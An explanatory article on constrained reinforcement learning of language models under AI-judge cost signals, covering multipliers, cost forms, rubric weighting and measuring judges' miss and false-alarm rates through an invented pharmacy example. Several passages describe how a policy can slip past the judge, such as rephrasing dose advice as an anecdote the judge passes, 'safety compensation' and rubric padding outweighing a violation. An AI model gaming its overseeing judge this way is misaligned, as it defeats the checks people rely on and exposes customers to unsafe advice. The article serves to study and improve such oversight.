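# How AI judges' errors in scoring rule violations carry through constrained training

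## Training a model under a limit set by an AI judge

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, another program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In constrained training, the developer tries to make replies as useful as possible while keeping the share that break a written principle under a stated limit. A training run produces thousands of replies, too many for people to check as they come, so a second AI model, called the judge, checks them for violations. Judges make mistakes, and the updates rely on their wrong verdicts as much as their correct ones.

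Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a customer-service model that answers questions about orders, opening hours and products but must not give individual medical advice. The model may repeat what a leaflet says about the maximum daily dose, but it may not tell a customer with kidney disease how many tablets to take tonight. Real developers face similar rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to build AI tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

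### Reward, cost and limit

The *policy* π(y|x) is the model being trained. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible reply y. The *reward* r(x, y) is a number that rates how useful the reply is. It often comes from a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies.

The judge reads the prompt x and the reply y and decides whether the reply breaks the principle. Its verdict becomes the *cost* c(x, y), which in the simplest case is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 otherwise. Some developers instead have the judge score a weighted list of criteria. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes this step as mapping rules in ordinary language, such as "Do not reveal private data", to cost functions.

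The *limit* d is the highest average cost that training allows. When each cost is 0 or 1, the average cost is the share of replies that the judge flags, so the limit corresponds directly to a rate of behaviour. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) use only 0/1 costs for this reason in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. For the pharmacy, d = 0.02 means the judge may flag at most 2% of replies.

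In *Lecture 10* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert describes another term in the objective, a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own replies, where π₀ is the reference model. A weight β sets the strength of the penalty. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) explains that without the penalty, a policy can start producing unnatural or low-quality text that the reward model scores highly.

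Together these give the constrained problem:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

E is the average over prompts and the policy's replies, and the condition limits only that average. A pharmacy model could meet a 2% limit overall and still break the rule in a third of its replies about children's doses, if such questions are rare enough. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) began with a condition that every reply had to satisfy, then replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the condition for every reply.

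### The training loop

Training algorithms do not handle a condition like "≤ d" directly. The usual method turns it into a price. A *multiplier* λ, never below zero, sets how much reward a flagged reply loses, and the algorithm adjusts that price as it goes:

1. The policy writes several replies to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each reply for usefulness, and the judge gives each a cost.
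3. An update makes replies with a high net score, r − λc, more likely and those with a low one less likely, while the KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point.
4. The algorithm compares the average judged cost ĉ with the limit and moves the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(ĉ − d)), where η is a step size.

The loop then repeats. If the judge flags more replies than the limit allows, λ rises and the penalty for flagged replies grows. If it flags fewer, λ falls and usefulness counts for more. A developer could set a fixed penalty by hand instead, but would then have to guess which weight produces the desired rate of flagged replies.

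In this example, d = 0.02, η = 10 and λ starts at 0. A customer asks whether to double a painkiller dose for a bad back. Reply A says how many tablets to take. It earns a reward of 3.0, and the judge flags it. Reply B gives the maximum dose on the leaflet and suggests asking the pharmacist. It earns 1.5, and the judge does not flag it.

| Batch | Judged violation rate | Change in λ | New λ | Net score of A | Net score of B |
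|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | +1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9% | +0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5% | +0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1% | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1% | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

After the first batch, A still scores higher than B. After the second it no longer does, and from then on training pushes the policy towards B. If λ fell back below 1.5, A would score higher again, the judge would flag more replies, and λ would rise. In a run that goes well, λ settles at a value where the judged violation rate equals the limit.

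In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that reads images and text, using an off-the-shelf AI scorer for the cost. The scorer returned a probability of harm rather than a yes or no. With a 10% limit on harmful help, the penalty weight λ rose to 2.0 and then fell to 1.4. With a 20% limit, λ peaked at 0.98 and was back at zero by step 53 of 80, after which the run behaved like one with no limit. With a 5% limit, λ was still rising when training stopped, so the limit was affecting the policy but had not been met.

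A detail of step 3 can stop the limit from working. Many developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that compares the replies to one prompt with each other and divides the differences by their spread. If the algorithm combines reward and cost before dividing, a change in λ also changes the divisor. Girgis and colleagues showed that this distorts the balance between reward and cost, so they standardise the two separately before combining them. A rising λ in the training log doesn't prove that the penalty is affecting the policy. In Han's set-up, where the reward on harmful prompts was itself a harm score, λ cancelled out completely. It climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm on unseen prompts ended at 10.2%, against 8.9% with no limit.

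### Where the method came from

The AI judge and the separate limit have different origins. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. For each comparison, they showed a language model a conversation, two candidate replies and one principle drawn at random from 16 they had written, and asked which reply was less harmful. They combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a single preference model on both sets, and used its score as the reward.

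Bai and colleagues combined harmlessness and helpfulness into one score and set no allowed rate of violations. When they trained too long, the model became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, later trained a separate preference model for each principle, but still merged their scores into one reward.

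Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF), from a group at Peking University, introduced the separate cost. Its labels came from 70 human annotators, whom Dai and colleagues selected by testing about 200 candidates. The annotators marked each question-and-answer pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the rankings increased agreement between annotators to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, from 61.65% when a single ranking covered both.

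The group used the harmlessness data to train a cost model, a 7-billion-parameter language model refitted to output one number. It was trained to give the more harmful of two replies the higher cost, and to score harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below. The average cost is not a violation rate, so a limit on it is harder to interpret than one such as "two in a hundred". The paper adds a number d to the average cost and requires the sum to stay at or below zero, so its limit, in the sense used here, is −d. The group set this limit to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

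The first of the three rounds started from Alpaca-7B, an open model that gave harmful and harmless replies in roughly equal numbers, and each later round started from the previous round's model. In every round the researchers collected fresh replies and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model and added the prompts that succeeded. The cost model separated safe from unsafe replies with 95.62% accuracy in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third.

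Annotators labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. This is good evidence that a limit can work with a judge that misclassifies about one reply in seven. However, the comparison includes the effects of three rounds of new data as well as the multiplier, so it does not show how much the limit contributed. The project's own annotators also supplied both the training labels and the final check, so any kind of harm they tended to overlook would probably be missing from both.

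Others have since adopted the formulation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard constrained RLHF objective and uses a cost model published by the Peking University group. Han completes the move from human labels to an AI judge under a separate limit by using a scorer that had not been trained for the task.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Identifying a judge's errors requires *reference labels*, the verdicts that a developer treats as true. These usually come from trained people and sometimes from a stronger panel of models. Each of the judge's verdicts falls into one of four cells when compared with these labels. The counts below are for an invented batch of 1,000 pharmacy replies.

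| | Judge flags the reply (cost 1) | Judge passes the reply (cost 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply breaks the principle** | Correct flag: 40 | **Missed violation: 10** |
| **Reply complies** | **False alarm: 19** | Correct pass: 931 |

The *missed-violation rate* m is the share of true violations that the judge fails to flag, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The *false-alarm rate* f is the share of compliant replies that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. The judged violation rate is 5.9%, and the true rate is 5.0%. These two rates are close only because the false alarms roughly offset the misses, and neither would change if all ten misses concerned children's doses.

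The term "false positive" can have opposite meanings in the original papers. Much of the relevant research concerns verifiable rewards, where a program or model checks whether an answer is correct and gives a reward if it is. "Positive" there means accepted, so *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. That corresponds to a missed violation here, and the survey's false negative corresponds to a false alarm. In papers on content filters, "positive" usually means flagged, so a false positive is a false alarm.

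### What the optimiser receives

The written principle plays no part in the policy update or the multiplier update. Both use only the number c. The effect is easiest to see in the ideal solution for a fixed λ, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes as the reference model tilted towards replies with a high net reward:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp[(r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β]

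A flag divides a reply's weight by exp(λ/β), which is about 55 when λ = 2 and β = 0.5. Suppose the pharmacy model can tell a customer how many tablets to take either with a plain instruction, which the judge flags, or with an anecdote about a customer with the same condition who took two, which the judge passes. If both start out equally likely and earn the same reward, the ideal policy gives the anecdote about 55 times as often. As replies shift from the instruction to the anecdote, the judged rate and λ both fall, just as they would if the model had stopped giving the advice. A harmless reply that the judge wrongly flags has its weight divided by the same factor.

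Han tested how training depends on the judge's numbers by cubing the scorer's probabilities in one set of runs before they reached the penalty and the limit. Cubing shrinks every probability but keeps their order, so the scorer ranked replies as well as before but gave far lower estimates of harm. In all three runs λ returned to zero, and harm on unseen prompts ended at 12.1% to 12.4%, no lower than without a limit. A different scorer, whose probabilities were not altered, made the opposite error. It gave an average refusal probability of 18% on harmless prompts where the labelled rate was 2%, so the multiplier on refusals climbed to 2.8 even though the model rarely refused these prompts.

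## Turning a written principle into a cost and a limit

The pharmacy's rule forbids individual medical advice. Before training starts, the developer has to decide what counts as advice, what score to give a violation and how that score enters the objective. Each decision changes which replies training favours, even when the judge applies its own reading of the rule without error.

### How the judge reads the principle

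Suppose a pregnant customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and the model answers that the leaflet tells pregnant women to ask a doctor first. A judge that reads the principle narrowly passes the reply, because the model only repeated the leaflet. A judge that reads it broadly flags the reply, because the model applied the leaflet to one person's condition. Both readings fit the principle's wording, and training against them would produce different models.

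He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often judges disagree like this. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude into rules about a single reply. Five open models then judged whether replies in real conversations complied. On 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. On two, including a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. All five judges tended to read the rules broadly, but most of them read some rules narrowly. A developer who swaps one judge model for another may therefore change what a rule means in practice, even if its wording stays the same.

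One of the two remedies the team tried was to tell the judges how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies borrowed from law, such as keeping to the literal text or following the rule's purpose. On the five most contested rules, judges given no strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most, though on some rules only a few of the strategies helped.

The other remedy was to reword the rule. A language model proposed new versions, and the procedure kept those that produced less disagreement. For example, a rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture and similar treatment was changed to say they must "not promote or condone" it. Average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale where 0 means all readings agree and 1 means they split evenly. The readings in this test came from one model under 12 different instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about whether separate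 models would agree.

The rewording also changed the rule. Taken literally, the first version prohibits a pancake recipe because the recipe opposes nothing, while the second version allows it. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revision saw no substantial change in meaning, and the new version is probably closer to what the drafters wanted. But the procedure rewards agreement, and He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee that a rule matches the rule-maker's intent. Someone at the pharmacy still has to decide the pregnant customer's case and write the answer into the rule.

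*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's choices with people's. The judge, a small open model called Llama-3-8B, chose between two replies according to one principle at a time. Across 185 principles, it agreed with people 57.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement on a principle against giving medical advice was 51.3%, among the lowest.

The model may still be able to recognise medical advice, because the people chose the reply they found more helpful or less harmful without this principle in mind, and most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with medicine. On a separate set of 50 hand-written cases, built to test ten principles directly, the same model chose correctly 90% of the time. This result is closer to what a developer needs to know, although the cases were few and clear-cut.

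In the study, principles that asked for something good had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than principles that asked the reply to avoid something bad. But when the team trained a model on Anthropic's principles, the model did best on prohibitions. Under the medical-advice principle, a judge preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 62% of the time. Under a principle asking for friendly and socially acceptable answers, the figure was 26%. Prohibitions of specific behaviour also suit a cost better because a reviewer can point to the sentence that gives a dose, but can't point to one sentence where a reply fails to be friendly.

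### What the number measures

The cost model in Safe RLHF gives harmless replies a negative score and harmful ones a positive score. Suppose nine pharmacy replies score −1 each, and a tenth, which tells a customer with kidney disease to double the dose, scores +8. The average is (−9 + 8)/10 = −0.1, which meets a limit of 0 even though one reply in ten breaks the rule.

| Form of the cost | Average over the ten replies | Limit | Met? |
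|---|---|---|---|
| Signed score | −0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| Signed score, negatives counted as 0 | 0.8 | 0 | No |
| Yes or no | 0.1 | 0.02 | No |

With signed scores, the policy can offset more violations by making harmless replies blander. If harmless replies scored −2 instead of −1, ten replies that included two violations would still average 0.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They further trained a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Because the limit was already met, constraining the average cost did not improve safety further.

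A yes/no cost removes the problem, because a reply that is already safe cannot earn extra credit for being safer. But it doesn't record severity. Naming a dose for a child with liver failure gets the same cost as telling a healthy adult that one tablet should do. A developer who cares about the difference can give severe violations their own judge and limit. Using a probability between 0 and 1 as the cost is a compromise that needs care. An average of 0.1 over ten replies may mean that one scored 1 and the rest scored 0, or that each scored about 0.1.

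Peng and colleagues went further and required the cost to stay at or below zero for every prompt and reply, the condition that Safe RLHF had given up in favour of an average. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also call it hard to solve with neural networks. Rectified Policy Optimization gets at it indirectly, by penalising the average of max(C, 0), where C is the signed score. That average reaches zero only when no reply scores above zero. Each training step works as follows:

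1. The algorithm splits the batch into replies with C ≤ 0 and replies with C > 0.
2. For the first group, the update pursues usefulness alone. For the second, it pursues usefulness minus λ times the cost, and divides the result by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale.
3. The multiplier grows by a step size α times the batch average of max(C, 0), up to a fixed ceiling. It never falls.

The team also trained two copies of Llama3.2-3B, another small open model, one with this method and one with Safe RLHF. The cost model rated 91.5% of the first copy's replies safe, against 76.7% of the second's. Because the same cost model had supervised the training, ratings from an outside judge, GPT-4, are more telling. GPT-4 rated 68.6% and 45.9% of replies safe, so the method kept its advantage over Safe RLHF. The drop from 91.5% to 68.6% does not measure the cost model's errors, because GPT-4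 judged replies to a different set of prompts.

A limit on every reply works badly when the judge raises false alarms. Suppose the pharmacy's judge wrongly flags 2% of compliant replies, and the policy has stopped breaking the rule. With a yes/no cost and α = 10, λ still grows by 0.2 per batch and reaches 10 after 50 batches, unless it has a ceiling. The policy can stop this growth only by giving up the compliant replies that the judge flags. With an average limit of 2%, the same false alarms would not change λ.

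### A separate limit or a weighted criterion

Many developers set no separate limit and write the prohibition into a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for the resulting reward:

R(x, y) = clip[ Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ(positive wᵢ) ]

sᵢ is 1 if the reply matches criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for prohibited behaviour. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1.

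In the invented rubric below, reply C tells the customer with kidney disease how many tablets to take tonight, and reply D does not.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the leaflet's maximum dose | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when a pharmacist is available | +3 | Yes | No |
| Lists common side effects | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to store the tablets | +2 | Yes | No |
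| Gives individual medical advice | −4 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | (10 − 4)/10 = **0.6** | 5/10 = **0.5** |

The pharmacist's hours and the storage instructions add five points and the violation subtracts four, so training would still favour C even though the judge got every line right. The clip adds a smaller distortion. A reply that explains storage and gives individual advice scores −0.2, which the clip raises to 0, the score of an empty reply, so a second violation would not lower the score further.

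A multiplier has the same weakness at any single moment, since r − λc is also a sum. In the earlier example of the bad back, reply A's extra usefulness outweighed its violation until λ passed 1.5. But the multiplier keeps rising as long as the judged rate exceeds the limit, whereas the rubric's four points stay fixed however many violations the policy commits.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows what compensation can do in training where the rubric supplies the reward and there is no separate cost. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on medical rubrics with the formula above. Its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the criteria kept their wording but counted only in groups where every criterion had to be met, the model recovered about a third of that loss.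 This suggests that summing the criteria was part of the cause, though probably not all of it.

The same paper includes a test that needs no training. The experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer can test any rubric this way by inserting a violation and some padding into good replies and checking that the score drops.

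Several recent methods use a veto to stop high scores on some criteria from making up for failures on essential ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory". Their reward falls to zero if a reply fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by the verdict on each hard criterion, so a single 0 makes the reward zero. Raising the penalty in the pharmacy's rubric from −4 to −10 would have the same effect.

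Other designs are milder. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for the safety of tool-using AI agents, applies the penalty for breaking a strict criterion only within one group of criteria, and high marks in other groups can still offset it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) has a class of criteria that subtract points for a violation but give none for avoiding it, which keeps a reply from earning credit for things it did not do.

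Under a veto, a false alarm erases a reply's entire score. If the judge wrongly decides that reply D gives individual advice, D drops from 0.5 to 0. If it flags every reply to a prompt, GRPO has no differences to compare and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A veto also has no tolerated violation rate for the developer to set.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) compared the two approaches. One version used the rubric only to accept or reject whole groups of sampled replies, and the other merged the rubric's score into the reward. The version with the separate rubric did better on medical questions and on a paragraph-revision task, where the merged version stopped making revisions. Rejecting groups differs from limiting an average, so this result supports a multiplier only by analogy. Together with the arithmetic above, though, it makes a separate limit the better choice for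 a prohibition when the developer can specify a tolerable rate of violations.

### A moving multiplier or a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that a moving multiplier makes training unstable and takes constant tuning. They replace it with a penalty of fixed weight that applies only above the limit:

maximise E[r] − λ · max(0, E[c] − d)

The training objective also includes the usual KL penalty. The cost penalty is zero while the average judged cost is under the limit. Above the limit, it applies at full weight immediately, without λ having to increase first.

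Their theorem leaves out the KL penalty and assumes rewards between −R and R. It states that if λ ≥ R/ε, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof is by contradiction. If the best policy exceeded the limit by more than ε, its objective would be below R − λε, which is at most zero. A policy that respects the limit incurs no penalty, so its objective equals its reward. The proof assumes that this reward is at least zero, which would make the compliant policy better than the supposed best one.

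The assumptions allow negative rewards, however. If R = 1, ε = 0.1 and λ = 10, the only policy within the limit could earn −1, while a second policy earns +1 but exceeds the limit by 0.15. The second policy's objective is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the first policy's −1, even though its excess is larger than the theorem's bound. The argument is valid if λ ≥ 2R/ε, or if rewards run from 0 to R. With λ = 20, the second policy scores −2, which is lower than the first policy's −1.

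With the corrected constant, if rewards ran from −3 to 3, a λ of 30 would guarantee only that the average cost exceeds the limit by no more than 0.2. Reducing that excess to 0.01 would require a λ of 600. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ that works in trials instead of setting it from the theorem. When they tuned λ between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a model's safety training, stayed above the cost model's threshold. With λ fixed at 30, every reply fell below the threshold, but many lost much of their helpfulness score. Because c in the theorem is the cost model's output, even an exact solution bounds only the harm as scored by that model, not the true harm.

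The team also replaced the cost model. Safe RLHF's version had learned from both rankings and safe-or-unsafe labels, and Pandit and colleagues argue that the rankings can overwhelm the labels. In their example, one very safe reply has a cost fixed at −0.9. A second reply is also safe, but annotators always rank it as the more harmful of the two. N comparisons push its cost C₂ up, and K labels push it down. The forces balance where

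N · [1 − σ(C₂ + 0.9)] = K · σ(C₂)

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At C₂ = 0.1, this gives N/K ≈ 1.95. Since K replies form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, N/K equals (K − 1)/2, which passes 1.95 once there are five replies. A reply labelled safe would then have a cost above zero.

The example does not match the loss that Safe RLHF uses. Pandit and colleagues write that loss elsewhere in the paper with a label on both replies in every comparison, so a reply gains labels as fast as it gains rankings. Setting N equal to K moves the balance point to C₂ = −0.45, on the safe side of the line, however many replies there are. Ranking still pulls the milder of two safe replies towards the line, where a little noise could push it across, but the pull does not grow with the number of replies in the way Pandit and colleagues claim.

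In their tests, the older cost model flagged far too many safe replies. On 1,000 labelled examples from the Safe RLHF data, it caught all 534 unsafe replies but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier that the team trained on the same data, using only safe and unsafe labels, caught 526 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 22 safe ones. The older model's accuracy here was 58%, far below the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported for theirs. A misplaced cut-off could produce this pattern just as well as a flaw in the ranking loss.

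To separate the two changes, the team trained a policy with each combination, and people judged the replies:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new judge alone raised safety by 11.3 points, and the new penalty alone raised it by 6.3. Together they raised it by 29.6. The prompts came from the team's own collection, in which one expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of the roughly 3,680 examples. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on 2,500 examples from the same collection.

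In another human check, both policies answered 1,000 prompts from the collection's test set. Both cost models scored every reply, and experts reviewed the replies for safety.

| Replies from | Cost model | Replies passed | Unsafe among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF policy | New classifier | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| New policy | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
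| New policy | New classifier | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

Pandit and colleagues take this as evidence that the new classifier is more accurate. About one in eleven of the Safe RLHF policy's replies that each model passed was unsafe, but the new classifier passed many more replies. The experts confirmed that 714 of the 786 replies it passed were safe. The older model passed only 86 safe replies, so it wrongly flagged at least 628. The new classifier also did better on harmless material outside the team's own data. XSTest, a public benchmark, includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words. When scoring the Safe RLHF policy's replies to these prompts, the new classifier handled 225 correctly and the older model handled 18.

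The published counts leave out the unsafe replies that each model flagged, so they only set bounds on the missed-violation rates. At least 714 of the thousand replies were safe, so at most 286 were unsafe. The classifier passed 72 of those, which means it missed at least 25% of the Safe RLHF policy's violations. The older model missed 8 out of at least 72, or at most 11%. On replies from the policy trained against it, the classifier missed at least 56 of at most 158 violations, or at least 35%. If used to enforce a limit, the older model would suppress hundreds of harmless replies, while the classifier would leave a quarter or more of the violations unpenalized.

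## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

Before training starts, a developer can collect reference labels for a sample of replies and use them to measure the judge's miss rate, not just bound it as with those two cost models. Most of the effort goes into finding enough violations, because a reasonably well-behaved model produces few and the judge catches some of those.

### Building the labelled set

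The check that takes the least work is to review only the replies the judge flagged. This shows how many flags are wrong, but it can't reveal violations the judge missed, because those are all among the replies it passed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has this gap on a large scale. Its team tried to get harmful replies out of four open models, ran a safety judge on the replies, and had people label 6,642 that the judge had flagged. Only 1,437 of these (22%) were harmful, so 78% of the labelled flags were wrong (the paper's text swaps the two percentages). The judge's false-alarm rate, meaning the share of all harmless replies that it flagged, is unknown because nobody labelled the replies it passed. Its missed-violation rate is unknown for the same reason. The team skipped the passed replies because almost all of them were refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling them would have used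 up the budget.

A developer needs people to label some of the replies to estimate the judge's miss rate. Suppose the pharmacy model writes 100,000 replies, with the same proportions as the invented batch of 1,000 earlier. The judge flags 5,900 and passes 94,100. People label 500 flagged replies and 1,500 passed ones, each set chosen at random.

| Judge's verdict | Replies | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations in all replies |
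|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,900 | 500 | 339 | 4,000 |
| Passed | 94,100 | 1,500 | 16 | 1,000 |

The estimated missed-violation rate is 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%. Dividing the raw counts, 16 by 355, would give 4.5%, which is too low because people labelled one in 12 flagged replies but only one in 63 passed replies. Each miss they found stands for about 63 replies, so the estimate is imprecise. Chance variation in those 16 misses alone makes anything from about 13% to 29% plausible.

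The same number of labels gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge misses violations if the developer samples more heavily where misses are likely, such as questions about doses, and then divides each group's count of misses by its sampling rate. The developer still needs to label some replies of every kind to find misses where nobody expected them.

Random sampling may turn up no examples of a rare but serious violation, such as giving a dose for a child with liver failure. The developer can plant examples by adding the forbidden sentence to a compliant reply, or by asking a model to break the rule on purpose. A person should confirm that each planted reply breaks the principle. The developer should count planted cases separately, because it chose how many there are and how obvious to make them. They show whether the judge detects a particular kind of violation, but not how often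 the policy commits it.

Each principle should also have its own labels. If the pharmacy has one rule against individual medical advice and another against revealing customers' orders, a single "unsafe" label could hide the fact that the judge catches every privacy breach but misses half the medical advice. The people labelling should not see the judge's verdict, because it could sway them in borderline cases.

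### How many violations are enough

Suppose people find 50 true violations, 5 of which the judge missed. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The result is consistent with a judge that misses one violation in 30 or one in five. Even if the judge had missed none of the 50, the interval would still include a true miss rate of 7%.

The precision of the judge's estimated miss rate depends on the number of violations found, however many replies people read to find them. If 1% of replies break the rule, people must label about 5,000 random replies to find 50 violations. Narrowing the interval to between 7.5% and 13% takes about 500 violations, 50 of them missed by the judge, and therefore about 50,000 labels. This is the main reason to sample unevenly and to plant violations.

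These intervals also assume that each reply is independent evidence. Ten replies to one question about ibuprofen tend to have the same wording and the same error, so they provide less evidence than ten replies to different questions.

False alarms are easier to measure because compliant replies are common. About 4,950 of the same 5,000 labels would be for compliant replies, enough to tell a false-alarm rate of 2% from one of 3%.

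### Choosing the denominator

The same counts can make a judge look nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on which total the developer divides by. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for models that take spoken questions in *SARSteer*, using an AI judge to decide whether each reply was harmful. To check the judge, people labelled 500 replies from five models without knowing which model had written each reply, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

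| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **People: unsafe** | 183 | 3 |
| **People: safe** | 43 | 271 |

The judge missed 3 of the 186 replies that people had labelled unsafe, a false-negative rate of 1.6%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 4.6%. The paper gives this rate as "only 3/500", or 0.6%, which counts the 314 replies labelled safe, where there was no violation to miss. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of those 314, a false-alarm rate of 13.7%.

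The choice makes little practical difference here because more than a third of the sample was unsafe. It matters much more when violations are rare. If a judge is tested on 500 replies, 3 of which are violations, and misses all 3, its "rate" is also 3/500.

In the same table, 43 of the 226 replies that the judge flagged (19%) were safe, and 3 of the 274 it passed (1.1%) were unsafe. Both percentages, and the overall agreement of 90.8%, would change with the share of unsafe replies in the sample, even if the judge's error rates on safe and unsafe replies stayed the same. If only 1% of replies were unsafe, about 93% of this judge's flags would be wrong.

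In all 43 false alarms, the model refused clearly and then added harmless text on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge reacts to the topic. In an evaluation, these errors only make the results look slightly worse than they are. If training used the judge's scores to limit violations, the errors would do more damage, because they would penalise the reply the pharmacy most wants, which declines to name a dose, explains why kidney disease matters and sends the customer to the pharmacist.

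### Whose verdicts count as true

All of these rates depend on the reference labels. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resist jailbreaks and had two AI judges score the same 400 replies from it. The judges, Llama Guard (a widely used safety classifier) and one based on a DeepSeek model, agreed on 361 replies, or 90%.

| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe |
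|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard: unsafe** | 36 | 26 |
| **Llama Guard: safe** | 13 | 325 |

If Llama Guard's verdicts are all correct, the DeepSeek judge misses 26 of 62 violations, or 42%. If the DeepSeek judge's verdicts are all correct, Llama Guard misses 13 of 49, or 27%. The table doesn't show which judge is more accurate, and both may have missed some of the same violations.

The choice of judge also affected how large the benefit of training appeared to be. On 252 prompts, Llama Guard rated the original model's reply unsafe and the trained model's reply safe. The DeepSeek judge gave the same pair of ratings on only 146 of them. It rated nearly all the new replies safe, but it also rated at least 100 of the old ones safe. After reading some of the cases, Shen and colleagues concluded that the DeepSeek judge mainly had a higher threshold for calling a reply unsafe.

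A stronger panel of models can replace human labellers on clear cases, but borderline cases are harder. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four leading models judged whether an assistant had taken a side in each of 300 conversations. Each pair of judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations, mostly where the assistant's position was ambiguous. A developer could raise the judge's measured accuracy by dropping such cases from the labelled set, but the policy would still produce them in training.

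People also have to agree on what counts as a violation. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that counts only usable instructions as harmful would appear to miss violations under that definition. The pharmacy likewise has to decide, for example, whether a harmless but wrong answer about a customer's own dose counts as individual advice.

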